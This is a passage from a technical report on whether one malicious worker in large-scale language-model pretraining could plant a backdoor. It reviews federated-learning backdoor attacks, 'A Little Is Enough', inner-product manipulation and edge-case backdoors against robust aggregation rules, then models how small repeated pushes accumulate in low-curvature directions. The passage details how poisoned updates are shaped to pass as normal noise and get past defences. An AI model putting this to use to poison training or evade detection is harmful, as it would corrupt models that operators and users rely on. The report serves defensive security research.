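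With one attacker among the 30 participants in every round, a limit of 3 on update length stopped the backdoor and hardly affected the main task. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit left most of them untouched. A limit of 5 was too loose by itself, but adding a little random noise to the weights after clipping made it work better. Even without a limit, the attack was less successful when fewer than about 1% of users were malicious.

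Averaged over 30 participants, a limit of 3 leaves the attacker a contribution of 0.1 per round. Even a limit of 10, which did not stop the attack, would leave only 0.01 among 1,000 participants. By this measure, one worker in a thousand is far below the level that worked in the experiment. However, the comparison covers only single rounds, and a worker can contribute a small amount in many rounds. *K2-V2* describes a loss spike around step 464,000 of its run, so a worker in a run that long would have hundreds of thousands of chances. A length limit also doesn't restrict direction. The survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020) points out that attackers can adapt model replacement to stay within limits on both length and variance, using perturbations designed to look like normal noise.

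Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) give the most optimistic assessment of federated learning in *Back to the Drawing Board*. They argue that earlier experiments assumed far too many malicious participants. If 25% of participants were malicious, an app with a billion installations would have 250 million compromised phones. They consider it realistic for attackers to control at most 0.01% of participants if they rewrite updates directly, and at most 0.1% if they only poison data. Their experiments test attacks that lower a model's general accuracy, not backdoors.

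At these shares, plain averaging still produced usable models, but it is unclear how much accuracy they lost. For direct manipulation on one handwriting task, the paper's introduction reports a drop of ten percentage points, and its results section reports about two. Limiting the length of updates kept the loss to 1% or less on all three of the paper's datasets. In a longer test with 0.1% of participants malicious, the loss with this limit was just under 5% after 5,000 rounds, and there was no damage with either of two more elaborate aggregation rules.

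This reassurance applies less well to one worker in a large cluster. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the robustness of plain averaging to the server sampling only 25 to 50 participants out of thousands, so that many rounds include no malicious ones. Once the server picks a malicious participant that sends an update of unlimited size, the model stops learning. A data-parallel worker takes part in every step, and one worker in 1,000 is ten times the share they consider realistic for direct manipulation.

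Their argument about the difficulty of an attack may carry over better to a training cluster, which resembles a federation of up to 100 organizations more than it resembles a billion phones. In such federations, where every organization takes part in every round, they consider direct manipulation unlikely because the attacker would have to break into a professionally run system and stay there. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) also describes model replacement as very effective but less realistic in practical systems.

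### Language models without a central server

All of those experiments used small networks. *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) shows that a single attacker can also plant a backdoor in language models with seven or eight billion weights, although the conditions favour the attacker. Sixteen nodes fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat or Qwen3-8B without a central server. Each trained only an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. In each of 24 rounds, every node trained on its own data, exchanged adapters with three neighbours, and averaged their adapters with its own. An attacker's adapter therefore made up a quarter of each neighbour's average.

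The attacker inserted a trigger word into 15% or 30% of its training instructions, depending on the dataset, and replaced the answers with a fixed refusal. It did not need to scale up what it sent to its neighbours. By the last three rounds, the neighbours refused 48% to 63% of triggered requests across four combinations of model and dataset, each averaged over three runs. Results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points in one combination. With Llama-2 on one dataset, the refusal rate of the worst-affected honest node reached 78%, compared with 5% without an attacker, but the two rates hardly differed for the first twelve rounds.

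In the main experiments, the attacker also ignored every adapter it received. The averaging rule implies that if the honest nodes had stopped training and only averaged, they would all eventually have converged to the attacker's adapter. A worker in synchronous data-parallel training can't pull the others toward its own weights this way, because they never average their weights with its copy.

The paper's defence, CHORUS, cut the attack success rate among the neighbours to at most 2.2%. Each node prompts the adapters it receives and checks how readily they imitate a refusal, then pools the results with the sender's other neighbours. It also looks for refusal phrases that an adapter seems to have memorized. CHORUS caught every malicious adapter in the main experiments and rejected at most 4.7% of the honest ones, but made the process three to four times slower. CHORUS would be hard to apply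 at every pretraining step, because one worker's gradient is not a model and can't be prompted.

*Ghost in the Cloud*, a paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, reported that a single participant in geographically distributed training could weaken the safety alignment of three widely used language models, with an attack success rate of 80%.

Attacks by larger groups are less informative about a lone worker. In *FedGraph*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models with ten participants, up to four of them malicious. Under plain averaging, the refusal backdoor in their Llama-2 model worked on 40% to 91% of triggered inputs, depending on the type of attack. Their defence relies on malicious updates resembling one another more than honest updates do, which requires more than one attacker.

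### Why local training gives an attacker more leverage

Dilution alone does not explain why lone attackers did so well in these experiments. If a participant takes 100 local steps towards a backdoor, averaging over N participants leaves the equivalent of 100/N steps. A data-parallel worker that pushes in the same direction for 100 consecutive steps contributes the same total. Some of the lone attackers' advantage over such a worker comes from the smaller number of participants, since one adapter in four or one update in 30 is a much larger share than one gradient in 1,000.

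But local training also lets the attacker build the whole backdoor before its update is averaged with the others. Every local step starts from weights that contain all of the attacker's earlier steps undiluted, so the attacker can train until the backdoor works, test it, and send the complete change. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the attacker made six passes over its data where honest participants made two. A data-parallel worker can also train a backdoored copy in private, but it can only deliver the change through many separate gradients. Each is averaged with the other workers' gradients, the clip and the optimizer act on that average, and the shared weights keep changing throughout.

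Honest workers also respond much sooner when averaging happens at every step. They compute their next gradients from the new weights, so if the malicious update has damaged ordinary predictions, they start to repair the damage one step later. With local training, they can't start until the next round. Honest workers don't directly correct the response to a trigger that is missing from their data in either case, though their other updates may still disturb it.

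Finally, participants in federated learning train locally on different data, so large, unusual updates are normal. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that federated learning is meant to include people with atypical data, so the server has to accept models that differ greatly from the shared one. They also trained backdoored models with a penalty for looking abnormal, and these got past fairly sophisticated detectors. Chen and colleagues found that, with language models too, updates from honest participants were so scattered that a normal update was hard to define. In a data-parallel run with well-mixed text, however, all the workers draw from nearly the same distribution, so differences in their data would not explain a gradient 32 times the usual length.

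Some language-model pretraining works more like federated learning. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter model trained over ordinary internet connections by participants who could join and leave without permission. They exchanged heavily compressed updates only occasionally, and a validation system called Gauntlet checked their contributions. The federated experiments are a much closer guide to a run like this than to a cluster that averages gradients at every step.

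## Perturbations that pass as normal noise: "A Little Is Enough" and inner-product manipulation

One defence against an oversized contribution is to cap the length of each gradient. Another is to replace the average with a robust aggregation rule, which filters out unusual gradients. Two attacks published in 2019 get past such rules with gradients that look ordinary. Both relied on large groups of colluding workers, so whether a single worker could use them depends on how their strength changes as the group shrinks.

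### Four rules that replace the average

Most of these rules require an assumed upper limit, m, on how many of the N workers are malicious.

- The coordinate-wise median takes each weight separately and uses the middle value among the N gradients.
- The trimmed mean also works weight by weight, dropping the most extreme values and averaging the rest. The version that Baruch and colleagues tested averages the N − 2m values nearest the median.
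- Krum compares whole gradients. It scores each one by adding up the squared distances to its N − m − 2 nearest neighbours, then uses the gradient with the lowest score as the entire update.
- Bulyan runs Krum repeatedly, setting the winner aside each time, until it has N − 2m gradients. For each weight it then averages the N − 4m values nearest the median of that set.

A large error in one weight barely changes the distance between two gradients with a million entries, so Krum can accept a gradient that contains one. Bulyan's second stage catches such errors by comparing the gradients' values for each weight separately, but it discards most of those values. With 51 workers and an allowance for 12 malicious ones, the final average for each weight covers just three values. Bulyan also needs about three-quarters of the workers to be honest, while the other rules need only a majority.

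### How attackers choose the size of the shift

"A Little Is Enough", by Baruch and colleagues, attacks the assumption behind these rules that a harmful gradient must lie far from the honest ones. The malicious workers first compute honest results on their own data and use them to estimate, for each weight, the mean μ and standard deviation σ across all workers. They then all send the same value, μ + zσ.

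Against the median, the attackers want their shared value to end up in the middle of the ranking. For that they need a majority at or beyond it. They don't have one, so they count on honest workers who happen to lie even further out on the same side. The number they need is

$$s = \left\lfloor \tfrac{N}{2} + 1 \right\rfloor - m$$

and the preprint takes the largest z that satisfies

$$\Phi(z) < \frac{N-s}{N}$$

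where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. The paper's example has 24 malicious workers out of 50. A majority is 26, so s = 2. The right-hand side is 48/50 = 0.96, and a table of the normal distribution gives z = 1.75.

There is a problem with the denominator. The formula treats all 50 workers as candidates for lying further out, but only 26 of them are honest. A reviewer of the conference submission by Baruch and colleagues suggested writing the condition as

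$$\Phi(z) \le \frac{N-m-s}{N-m}$$

which counts honest workers only. For the same example it gives 24/26 = 0.923 and a z of about 1.43. This version fits the logic of the attack better. If the noise is normal, two or more of the 26 honest workers lie beyond 1.75σ on only about 28% of the weights, compared with about 60% for 1.43σ (calculated here). The larger shift isn't wasted on the remaining weights, though. There the median still lands on or near the highest honest values, so it has moved a long way from the centre.

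For a lone worker the two formulas agree. The table gives z for a run with N = 1,000, calculated here from each.

| Malicious workers | Honest workers needed further out (s) | z, preprint's formula | z, reviewer's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 491 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 401 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 240 | 261 | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| 480 | 21 | 2.03 | 1.75 |

One malicious worker needs 500 of the 999 honest workers to lie further out than it does, which happens only if its value sits at the mean, where it changes nothing. Baruch and colleagues remark that z can grow with the total number of workers, because s may still equal 2 in a larger cluster, but this holds only if the number of attackers grows too. With 1,000 workers, s = 2 means that 499 are malicious.

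A single worker can shift the median slightly but can't control it. Adding one extreme value to 999 honest ones moves the median by half the gap between neighbouring values in the middle of the ranking. With normal noise, that is about 0.00125σ, however extreme the value is (calculated here). Under plain averaging, a worker would get the same result by shifting its own value by 1.25σ. The median therefore removes the advantage of sending an enormous gradient, but leaves a small shift about as effective as it is under averaging.

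Attackers also need several workers to estimate μ and σ well. With 12 malicious workers, the estimated mean for a typical weight is off by about σ/√12, or 0.29σ. A single worker has only one gradient per step, so its estimate of the mean is off by about σ, and it can't measure the spread between workers directly. *ByzShield*, a 2020 paper on a defence, notes that the attackers have to communicate to make the estimate jointly.

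### The backdoor experiment

An attacker who wants to stop the model from learning pushes every weight to the edge of the allowed range. A backdoor calls for a more selective use of the same range. In the version of Baruch and colleagues, the attackers start from the estimated mean weights μ and train a copy of the model on this loss:

$$\alpha\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}} + (1-\alpha)\sum_j \left(\frac{w_j-\mu_j}{z\sigma_j}\right)^2$$

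The first term rewards the wrong answer on triggered images. The second penalizes each weight's distance from the mean, divided by the deviation that the attackers expect to go undetected. The paper sets a small minimum for this divisor. The attackers then clip any weight still outside μ ± zσ to that range, and all send the result.

The experiment had 51 workers, 12 of them malicious, with z and α both set to 0.2. One model had nearly 80,000 weights and classified handwritten digits. The other had about a million weights and classified CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, with only 59.6% accuracy even without an attack. The trigger was a bright 5×5-pixel square in the upper-left corner, and the attackers wanted the model to classify any image containing it as class 0. They trained on 1,000 such images in every round.

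| Aggregation rule | Digits: ASR | CIFAR-10: ASR | Digits: accuracy on normal images | CIFAR-10: accuracy on normal images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | – | – | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |

The defences made the backdoor much more successful. On CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, the model assigned 7.3% of triggered images to the attackers' target class, which is no sign of a backdoor because random guessing among ten classes would give about 10%. With each of the three robust rules, the figure was more than 80%.

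This happened because the malicious workers looked more typical than the honest ones. Each honest result carries its own noise, but the malicious results were identical and close to the centre, so a rule that selects typical results will favour them. In the conference version's abstract, Baruch and colleagues write that the defences consistently selected the malicious workers and discarded legitimate ones. Bulyan can even increase the malicious share. If all 12 malicious results pass its first stage, they make up 44% of the 27 results in the second, although they came from only 24% of the workers.

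On CIFAR-10, the backdoor lowered ordinary accuracy by 4 to 8 percentage points under the robust rules. Baruch and colleagues think an operator training a model for a new task wouldn't notice the drop, because they would have no figure to compare it with. An operator who had a smaller trial run or a previous model of the same family would be better able to notice it.

In another run on the digits, with z = 1 and α = 0.5, the backdoor reached 100% even under plain averaging, while accuracy on normal images stayed at 95.6%. Dilution stops helping somewhere between the two settings, at least for this small network. With z = 0.2, the 12 workers could move the average by up to 0.047σ per weight, about a third of the noise left in it. With z = 1, they could move it by up to 0.235σ, or 1.7 times the noise. By the earlier z/√N calculation, one worker among 1,000 would have to shift its gradient by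 about 11σ to match the first ratio and 53σ to match the second, and neither shift would pass as normal noise.

Baruch and colleagues also tried an easier goal, making the model misclassify one particular training image. The model gave the chosen wrong label more than 95% of the time throughout training. Under plain averaging, the attack lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on the digits and 1.2 points on CIFAR-10. Memorizing one image is a much smaller change than learning a trigger that works on any image, so a lower threshold is unsurprising. In both experiments the attackers sent malicious updates in every round, so the success rates were measured while the model was still under attack.

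The sabotage version of the attack gives some idea of what happens with fewer attackers. On CIFAR-10, with 20% of workers malicious and a shift of 1σ, accuracy fell by 66% of its normal value under Krum, 52% under Bulyan and 45% under the trimmed mean, compared with 28% under plain averaging. Even with 5% of workers malicious, which is two or three out of 51, accuracy under Krum fell by 33%.

The formulas for z aren't sharp limits, either. In the sabotage test on digits, 12 of 51 workers shifted by 1.5σ and did damage under every rule, although the preprint's formula allows only 0.60σ for a group of that size and the reviewer's only 0.36σ (calculated here). The formulas give the largest shift at which the attackers fully control the median, but larger shifts still have a weaker influence.

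The conference reviewers raised concerns that apply to all these numbers. One called the experiments oversimplified because they used small datasets and a single fixed cluster. Another asked whether the 12 attackers had estimated μ and σ from their own data or had seen everyone's, because the paper's evaluation did not specify this.

### Inner-product manipulation

The theory behind robust rules usually guarantees that the output lies within some distance of the true gradient. Xie and colleagues showed that this is not enough to keep training on course. If g is the true gradient and the model takes a small step of size η against the aggregate v, the loss changes by about −η(g·v). For the loss not to rise, the inner product has to satisfy

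$$g \cdot v \ge 0$$

A bound on distance doesn't ensure this. Suppose g has length 0.1 and the rule guarantees a result v within 0.3 of it. Then v could be −g, which is only 0.2 away from g but points in the opposite direction. The problem gets worse as training proceeds, because the true gradient shrinks while the noise between workers remains.

In inner-product manipulation, the malicious workers send −ε times the average of the honest gradients, where ε is positive. The right size for ε depends on the aggregation rule.

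Large values work well against the median. In the earlier toy example, the three honest gradients are −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1. If two malicious workers add −4 and −2, the median of the five is −0.1, so the weight moves the wrong way. The attackers only had to push the median down to the lowest honest value, which already had the wrong sign because of noise.

Xie and colleagues prove a general version for the worst case, in which honest workers outnumber malicious ones by one. The attack can reverse descent whenever every entry of the true gradient is smaller than σ/√(N − m − 1), which is 0.29σ for 12 malicious workers out of 25. By contrast, a lone worker in 1,000 can move the median by at most 0.00125σ, so it can change the sign only on weights where the median was already that close to zero.

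Attacking Krum requires the opposite approach, a small reversed gradient. A huge one would be too far from the others to be chosen, but a small one sits close to the honest group. In the paper's example, the honest gradients are 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three malicious workers all send −0.1. Krum adds up the squared distances from each value to its four nearest neighbours and chooses the value with the lowest total. Each malicious value has two identical neighbours at distance zero and two honest ones, for a score of 0.0244. The best honest score is 0.0304, so Krum chooses −0.1, although the honest mean is about 0.22.

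Each experiment trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and was repeated ten times. The attack began only after the model had made some progress. Against the median, 12 of the workers were malicious. Training failed with ε at 0.1 and at 10, and it stalled when the attackers sent zeros. Against Krum, 11 were malicious. Training failed at small values of ε and even at 1, but Krum resisted the attack at 10 because the malicious gradients were then easy to recognize.

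Under plain averaging, one malicious worker can do very little of this. If the other N − 1 workers send g on average and it sends −εg, the average becomes

$$\bar g = \frac{(N-1)-\varepsilon}{N}\,g$$

The average points the wrong way only if ε exceeds N − 1. At N = 1,000 and ε = 1, it keeps 99.8% of its length and all of its direction. Suppose the honest average has a norm of 0.5 and a typical honest gradient a norm of 16, as in the earlier worked example. The malicious worker can then raise ε to 32 before its gradient is longer than a typical honest one. At that point the average still keeps 96.7% of its length, and training slows by about 3%. To reverse the average, the worker would have to send a gradient with a norm of about 500, like the oversized gradient in the previous section. In the eight-worker stage of Llama 3, the threshold for ε would be 7.

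Even a successful reversal would not plant a backdoor. The vector −εg contains only information about ordinary text, with its sign changed, so it makes the model worse at everything the honest workers are training it to do but contains nothing about a trigger. Xie and colleagues write that they can "backdoor" the two rules, but their experiments measure accuracy and training loss and include no trigger.

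The descent condition also doesn't protect against backdoors, because a rule could meet it at every step and still let one in. If the honest average has length 0.5 and an attacker adds a malicious part of length 0.5 at right angles to it, the inner product of the update with the honest average is 0.25. This is positive, and the loss on ordinary text keeps falling, but the malicious part makes up half of the update's squared length.

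### One worker in a thousand under each rule

With 12 attackers out of 51 workers, plain averaging did better than every robust rule, but that ranking doesn't carry over to a single attacker. The table compares the rules for N = 1,000 and m = 1. Its figures are this report's own calculations, which assume that the noise is normal, independent and equally large in every weight, and that the attacker pushes all weights by the same number of standard deviations.

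| Rule | Largest shift of one weight's update | Noise in the update without an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no limit on the worker | Unlimited | 0.032σ |
| Plain averaging, worker stays within 1σ | 0.001σ | 0.032σ |
| Median | 0.00125σ | 0.040σ |
| Trimmed mean | About 0.003σ | 0.032σ |
| Bulyan | About 0.001σ | 0.032σ |
| Krum | About 1σ | About 1σ |

The median, the trimmed mean and Bulyan all limit a lone worker's influence to between 3% and 10% of the noise. This is at most slightly more than the worker could achieve with a modest shift under plain averaging, and the rules also block the oversized gradients that make plain averaging so dangerous. The attack in "A Little Is Enough" makes these rules work in the attackers' favor only when there are enough attackers to shift what counts as typical.

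Krum is the exception because it uses the one gradient it selects as the whole update, so averaging doesn't dilute a malicious gradient. Baruch and colleagues note that only one worker needs to send the malicious values, although a few more help estimate the mean and spread.

That one worker can easily be chosen. Let T be the total variance of an honest gradient, summed over all weights. Two honest gradients each contain their own noise, so the squared distance between them is about 2T. A gradient exactly at the honest mean has a squared distance of only about T from each of the others, so it scores better than any honest worker. If it moves a distance δ from the mean, the squared distances rise to about T + δ², and its score stays better until δ² reaches T, which corresponds to a shift of one σ in every weight.

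The worker doesn't need a good estimate of the mean. When the honest average has a norm of 0.5 and the noise in a single gradient has a norm of 16, the mean is so close to zero by comparison that a gradient of all zeros would win too. Real noise is less evenly spread across directions than this calculation assumes, so an honest worker whose gradient happened to lie near the centre along the few dominant directions could lose by a smaller margin. Still, the drop in accuracy with 5% malicious workers suggests that the weakness is real.

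However, few operators of large runs would have a reason to choose Krum. With 1,000 workers, it discards the work of 999 at each step, and the remaining update is about 32 times as noisy as the average of all 1,000.

All the robust rules also take a lot of memory and computation at this scale, because they need each worker's gradient separately. At two bytes per entry, one gradient for a model with 400 billion weights takes up 800 gigabytes, and 1,000 gradients take up 800 terabytes. Machines can share that load by each handling a slice of the weights, but Krum also has to measure the distance between gradients for about 500,000 pairs of workers. Some newer rules have stronger mathematical guarantees but need more computation. According to *Watermarking for Byzantine Robust LLM Training* (2026), those rules cannot attain their guarantees at the scale of large language models, although work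 on practical versions is advancing.

A small shift can go undetected only because honest workers process different data, which makes their gradients differ. If two workers process the same data, their gradients should match almost exactly, and a shift of even 0.2σ would show. A conference reviewer of *A Little Is Enough* asked why the paper had not tested its attack on DRACO, a defence that uses redundant gradients and makes no assumption about what malicious workers send. *ByzShield* (2020) takes a related approach, and one of its test setups assigns each portion of the data to three workers. Doing that throughout a pretraining run would roughly triple the computation, so spot checks on a sample of steps seem more practical. They would resemble the replays that Google and ByteDance already use to find faulty hardware.

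### Small groups of attackers and language models

Both attacks have become standard tests for new aggregation rules, and the tests have mostly come to give the attacker more advantages. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for research on robust training, includes adaptive versions that tune the size of the shift. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) also searches for the most effective size. In *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (2026), the attackers know the data of all the other participants. These tests are demanding for a defence, but their results are a poor guide to what one worker could do with only its own data.

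The share of malicious participants in experiments has not fallen much either. *On Johnson-Lindenstrauss Transforms for Byzantine-Robust Optimization* (2026) tests inner-product manipulation with 70% of the participants malicious. Its methods reached a best accuracy of 83% to 88% under that attack, compared with 89% to 91% without an attack.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize this habit in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, noting that earlier attacks often needed 20% to 50% of participants to be malicious. In a federation of 100 where the server picks ten at random each round, an attacker who wants at least four of the ten almost every time would have to compromise 71 of the 100. In their own tests, 1% to 10% of participants are malicious and cannot scale up their updates, and the server uses plain averaging. Plain averaging matches practice fairly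 well, since only three of the 14 federated-learning platforms they list offer Krum or Bulyan.

Their test suite includes both 2019 attacks, but as sabotage rather than as ways to plant a backdoor. Across all the attacks they tried, tests in idealized settings often overstated the risk. Under practical conditions, results were less stable and varied more between datasets, and several attacks that had seemed strong either lost their effect or visibly harmed the main task.

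This supports the view that small groups are much weaker, but it doesn't settle the case of one data-parallel worker. If one participant in 100 is malicious and the server picks ten per round, the attacker takes part in only a tenth of the rounds. In those rounds, it supplies about a tenth of the average, a hundred times the share of one worker in 1,000. The data-parallel worker, by contrast, contributes a tiny share at every step.

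Tests on language models are scarce. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) trained ALBERT-large, an early language model, with malicious machines among the workers, but left out both attacks because the attackers would have needed an extra all-reduce among themselves at each step, which is hard to do efficiently across many machines. Colluding workers in a real cluster would face the same difficulty. They would have to exchange full-size gradients in the short time before the honest workers finish, and the extra traffic could slow the step or show up in network monitoring.

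*Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) reports a more recent test, on a very small language model with about 400,000 weights, trained to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time. Three of the 20 workers were malicious and shifted every entry by one standard deviation, using the true mean and spread of the honest workers. The operator blended each worker's contribution with its nearest neighbours, then combined the results with Krum, the median or a related rule. With the paper's own optimizer, the model's perplexity, a measure of its uncertainty about the next character, fell from above 60 before training to between 10.6 and 10.7. Two cruder attacks on the same model led to final values between 10.1 and 10.7.

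So the model learned under attack, and "A Little Is Enough" did at most slightly more harm than the alternatives. The total harm is unclear because the results table has no row for a run without an attack. The paper did not try to plant a backdoor. Its three attackers also had far more influence than a lone worker would. If the operator had used plain averaging, they would have moved the average by about two-thirds of its own noise at each step (calculated here), roughly 21 times as far as one worker in 1,000 would move it with the same shift.

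## How small pushes add up over many steps

At any single step, the push from a worker that stays within one standard deviation is almost lost in the noise. But pretraining can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and a malicious worker can push in the same direction at every one. The noise from honest workers changes direction from step to step, so much of it cancels out while the push adds up.

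### Drift against noise on one weight

We model one weight under plain gradient descent with a constant learning rate η. We assume that the noise is independent from step to step and, for now, that the loss on clean data doesn't depend on this weight. Figures below without a named source are our own calculations from the stated assumptions.

If the worker shifts its gradient by zσ at every step, the push moves the weight by ηTzσ/N after T steps. The noise in the average moves it by about ησ√(T/N) in a random direction. The ratio is

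$$\frac{\eta T z\sigma/N}{\eta\sigma\sqrt{T/N}} = z\sqrt{\frac{T}{N}}$$

The ratio of the accumulated shift to the noise reaches 1 after N/z² steps. With N = 1,000, that takes 1,000 steps for z = 1 and 100,000 steps for z = 0.1. The K2-V2 run went past step 464,000. By then the ratio for z = 1 would be about 22, and even a shift of 0.05σ per step would have added up to slightly more than the noise.

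Real runs lower the learning rate over time, but this changes the ratio little. If η falls linearly to zero, the final ratio is 0.87 times the value above. Adam changes the distances but also leaves the ratio about the same, as long as the push is small. For a push spread over many weights, the earlier correction also applies, and the ratio along the push becomes z√(d_eff T/N).

A ratio of 1 means that the drift is as large as the random wandering. It isn't a threshold for a backdoor, because the model may need a much larger or smaller change before it shows the behaviour. The formula also assumes that the push always points the same way. The most useful direction for a backdoor shifts as the other weights change, so if an attacker recalculates it, the steps will point in partly different directions and add up to less.

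### How curvature stops the drift

Most weights do affect the loss on clean data. Suppose the clean loss is quadratic, $\tfrac12 h x^2$, where x is the weight's distance from its best value and h is the curvature. Honest workers now send a correction hx on average, which grows as the weight moves away. Leaving out the noise and ignoring the 0.1% of the correction that the malicious worker could withhold, each step is

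$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\Big(hx - \frac{z\sigma}{N}\Big)$$

The drift ends where the correction balances the push, at

$$x = \frac{z\sigma}{Nh}$$

The weight covers about 63% of that distance in 1/(ηh) steps. Curvature also keeps the random wandering in check, and the ratio of displacement to noise settles at about z√(2/(ηhN)). That is the earlier formula with T replaced by 2/(ηh), so a push effectively accumulates only over the last 2/(ηh) steps. For N = 1,000 and z = 1:

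| ηh | Steps to cover 63% of the distance | Final displacement, in multiples of ησ | Final ratio to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 0.00001 | 100,000 | 100 | 14 |

If clean data hold a weight firmly in place, a lone worker can push on it for the whole run without moving it more than the noise does. The same push moves the weight 10,000 times as far in the last row of the table as in the first, and the weight takes 10,000 times as long to return once the push stops.

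Weight decay, the pull towards zero in AdamW, acts like a little extra curvature on every weight, including those that don't affect the clean loss. On such a weight, the accumulated effect of a small repeated push levels off at z/(λ√N), where λ is the decay strength. With illustrative values of λ = 0.1 and η = 0.0001, the limit is 0.32, and approaching it takes on the order of 100,000 steps. If the model's weights typically measure a few hundredths, this limit is well above their usual size, so weight decay barely restrains the push.

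### Why a triggered behaviour can lie in a flat direction

Small pushes therefore move the weights furthest in directions where the loss on clean data has low curvature. A backdoor can lie in such a direction. For example, a model with two inputs might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is zero unless the trigger is present. On clean data, w₂ is always multiplied by zero, so changing it doesn't affect the loss, and the curvature along w₂ is exactly zero. But an attacker who changes w₂ can change the output on triggered inputs by any amount.

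Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, prove a version of this for small fully connected networks. They look for a change Δ to one layer's weight matrix that satisfies Δx = 0 for that layer's input x on every clean example, but gives the wrong answer the attacker wants on the attacker's own examples. Such a change exists if the layer's inputs for all the examples are linearly independent and if small changes to the attacker's inputs could already fool the unmodified model. Its size is at most

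$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\rho}$$

where ε is the size of the input change that would fool the model, k is the number of attacker's examples, and ρ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of layer inputs. In other words, a model that is easy to fool has a backdoored version nearby. A matching lower bound shows that the change becomes large when the attacker's examples look almost the same to the network as clean ones.

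Linear independence is too strong a condition for language models. A layer with 8,192 input dimensions can have at most 8,192 linearly independent input vectors, but pretraining uses trillions of tokens. Clean text probably leaves few directions in such a layer completely free, so it is more useful to ask how weakly the text constrains each direction.

Suppose a fraction q of clean sequences activates the weights that a backdoor would use, and the rest don't affect them. The curvature h along those weights is then proportional to q, and the honest noise σ is proportional to √q. The final displacement zσ/(Nh) is therefore proportional to 1/√q. If the sequences that activate the weights are a million times rarer, the same z moves the weights a thousand times as far.

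At q = 0 there is no honest noise, so a worker that must stay within zσ can't push at all. Any non-zero entry would be an anomaly, as in the earlier case of a token that no honest worker sees. So an attacker who wants to stay hidden would choose something rare but not absent. Wang and colleagues also exclude inputs of probability zero from their attack, because they are easier to detect than inputs from the tail of the distribution.

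### Experiments with rare inputs

Their attack targets what they call edge cases, natural inputs that hardly ever occur in the training or test data, and uses no artificial trigger. In one task, the model learns to label photographs of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. In another, it learns to rate positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. The five tasks simulate federated learning with 200 to 80,000 participants, and the server picks 10, 30 or 100 of them per round. The models are small by today's standards.

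One experiment comes close to testing the role of curvature. Wang and colleagues gave some honest participants the attacker's rare inputs with correct labels, and compared cases where the attacker held 100%, 50% or 10% of these inputs. The backdoor weakened in all five tasks as the honest share grew, but it was still fairly strong at 50%.

They also varied how often the attacker took part, from every round down to one in a hundred. Rarer participation slowed the attack, but the backdoor still formed gradually if training went on long enough. In the three of the five tasks that had ten participants per round, an attacker who joined one round in a hundred would supply roughly 0.1% of all contributions. One data-parallel worker in a thousand supplies the same share, but the federated attacker delivers it in occasional large bursts.

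When malicious participants instead joined at random from a fixed pool, they made up 0.5% to 5% of all participants. In the strongest version of the attack, each malicious update also stayed within a set distance of the current model. This version got past a length limit and the paper's four other defences, including Krum.

Finding such a backdoor afterwards is hard in theory. Wang and colleagues show that checking whether a network agrees with a given function on all inputs is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case. They also argue that a backdoor can cover such a tiny region of inputs that gradient-based searches would almost certainly miss it. For example, a backdoor could activate only when the average of an input's n values exceeds 3/4. If those values are random numbers between 0 and 1, this happens with a probability of at most $e^{-n/8}$. (The paper's proof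 sketch sets the threshold at 1/2, which half of all inputs exceed, but the argument works with 3/4.) Both results concern worst cases, and an operator who has some idea of the trigger faces a much easier search.

### Rules with and without memory

The aggregation rules described so far look at one step at a time. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, prove that no rule of this kind can fully stop attackers who coordinate their pushes across steps. If a fraction δ of the workers is malicious, there are problems with curvature μ on which the final loss exceeds the best possible value by at least the order of

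$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

More training doesn't remove this error, and it grows without limit as the curvature falls, much like the displacement above. The result applies to plain averaging and to the median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan.

The proof compares two situations. In the first, every worker is honest, and each occasionally draws an unusual example with a large gradient that matters for the best solution. In the second, such examples don't exist, but malicious workers send the same large gradients at the same rate. A rule that keeps no record of which worker sent which gradient receives identical sets of gradients in both cases, so it must get at least one of them wrong. A rule with such a record could distinguish the two cases, because in the second the unusual gradients always come from the same few workers.

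The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log T) malicious workers, where T is the number of steps. For 464,000 steps that is 57 workers, or 5.7% of a thousand, so the theorem doesn't apply to a lone attacker. If unusual examples were common enough to matter, several honest workers would sometimes draw one at the same step, and one attacker can't imitate that. The drift formula still applies to a lone attacker under plain averaging.

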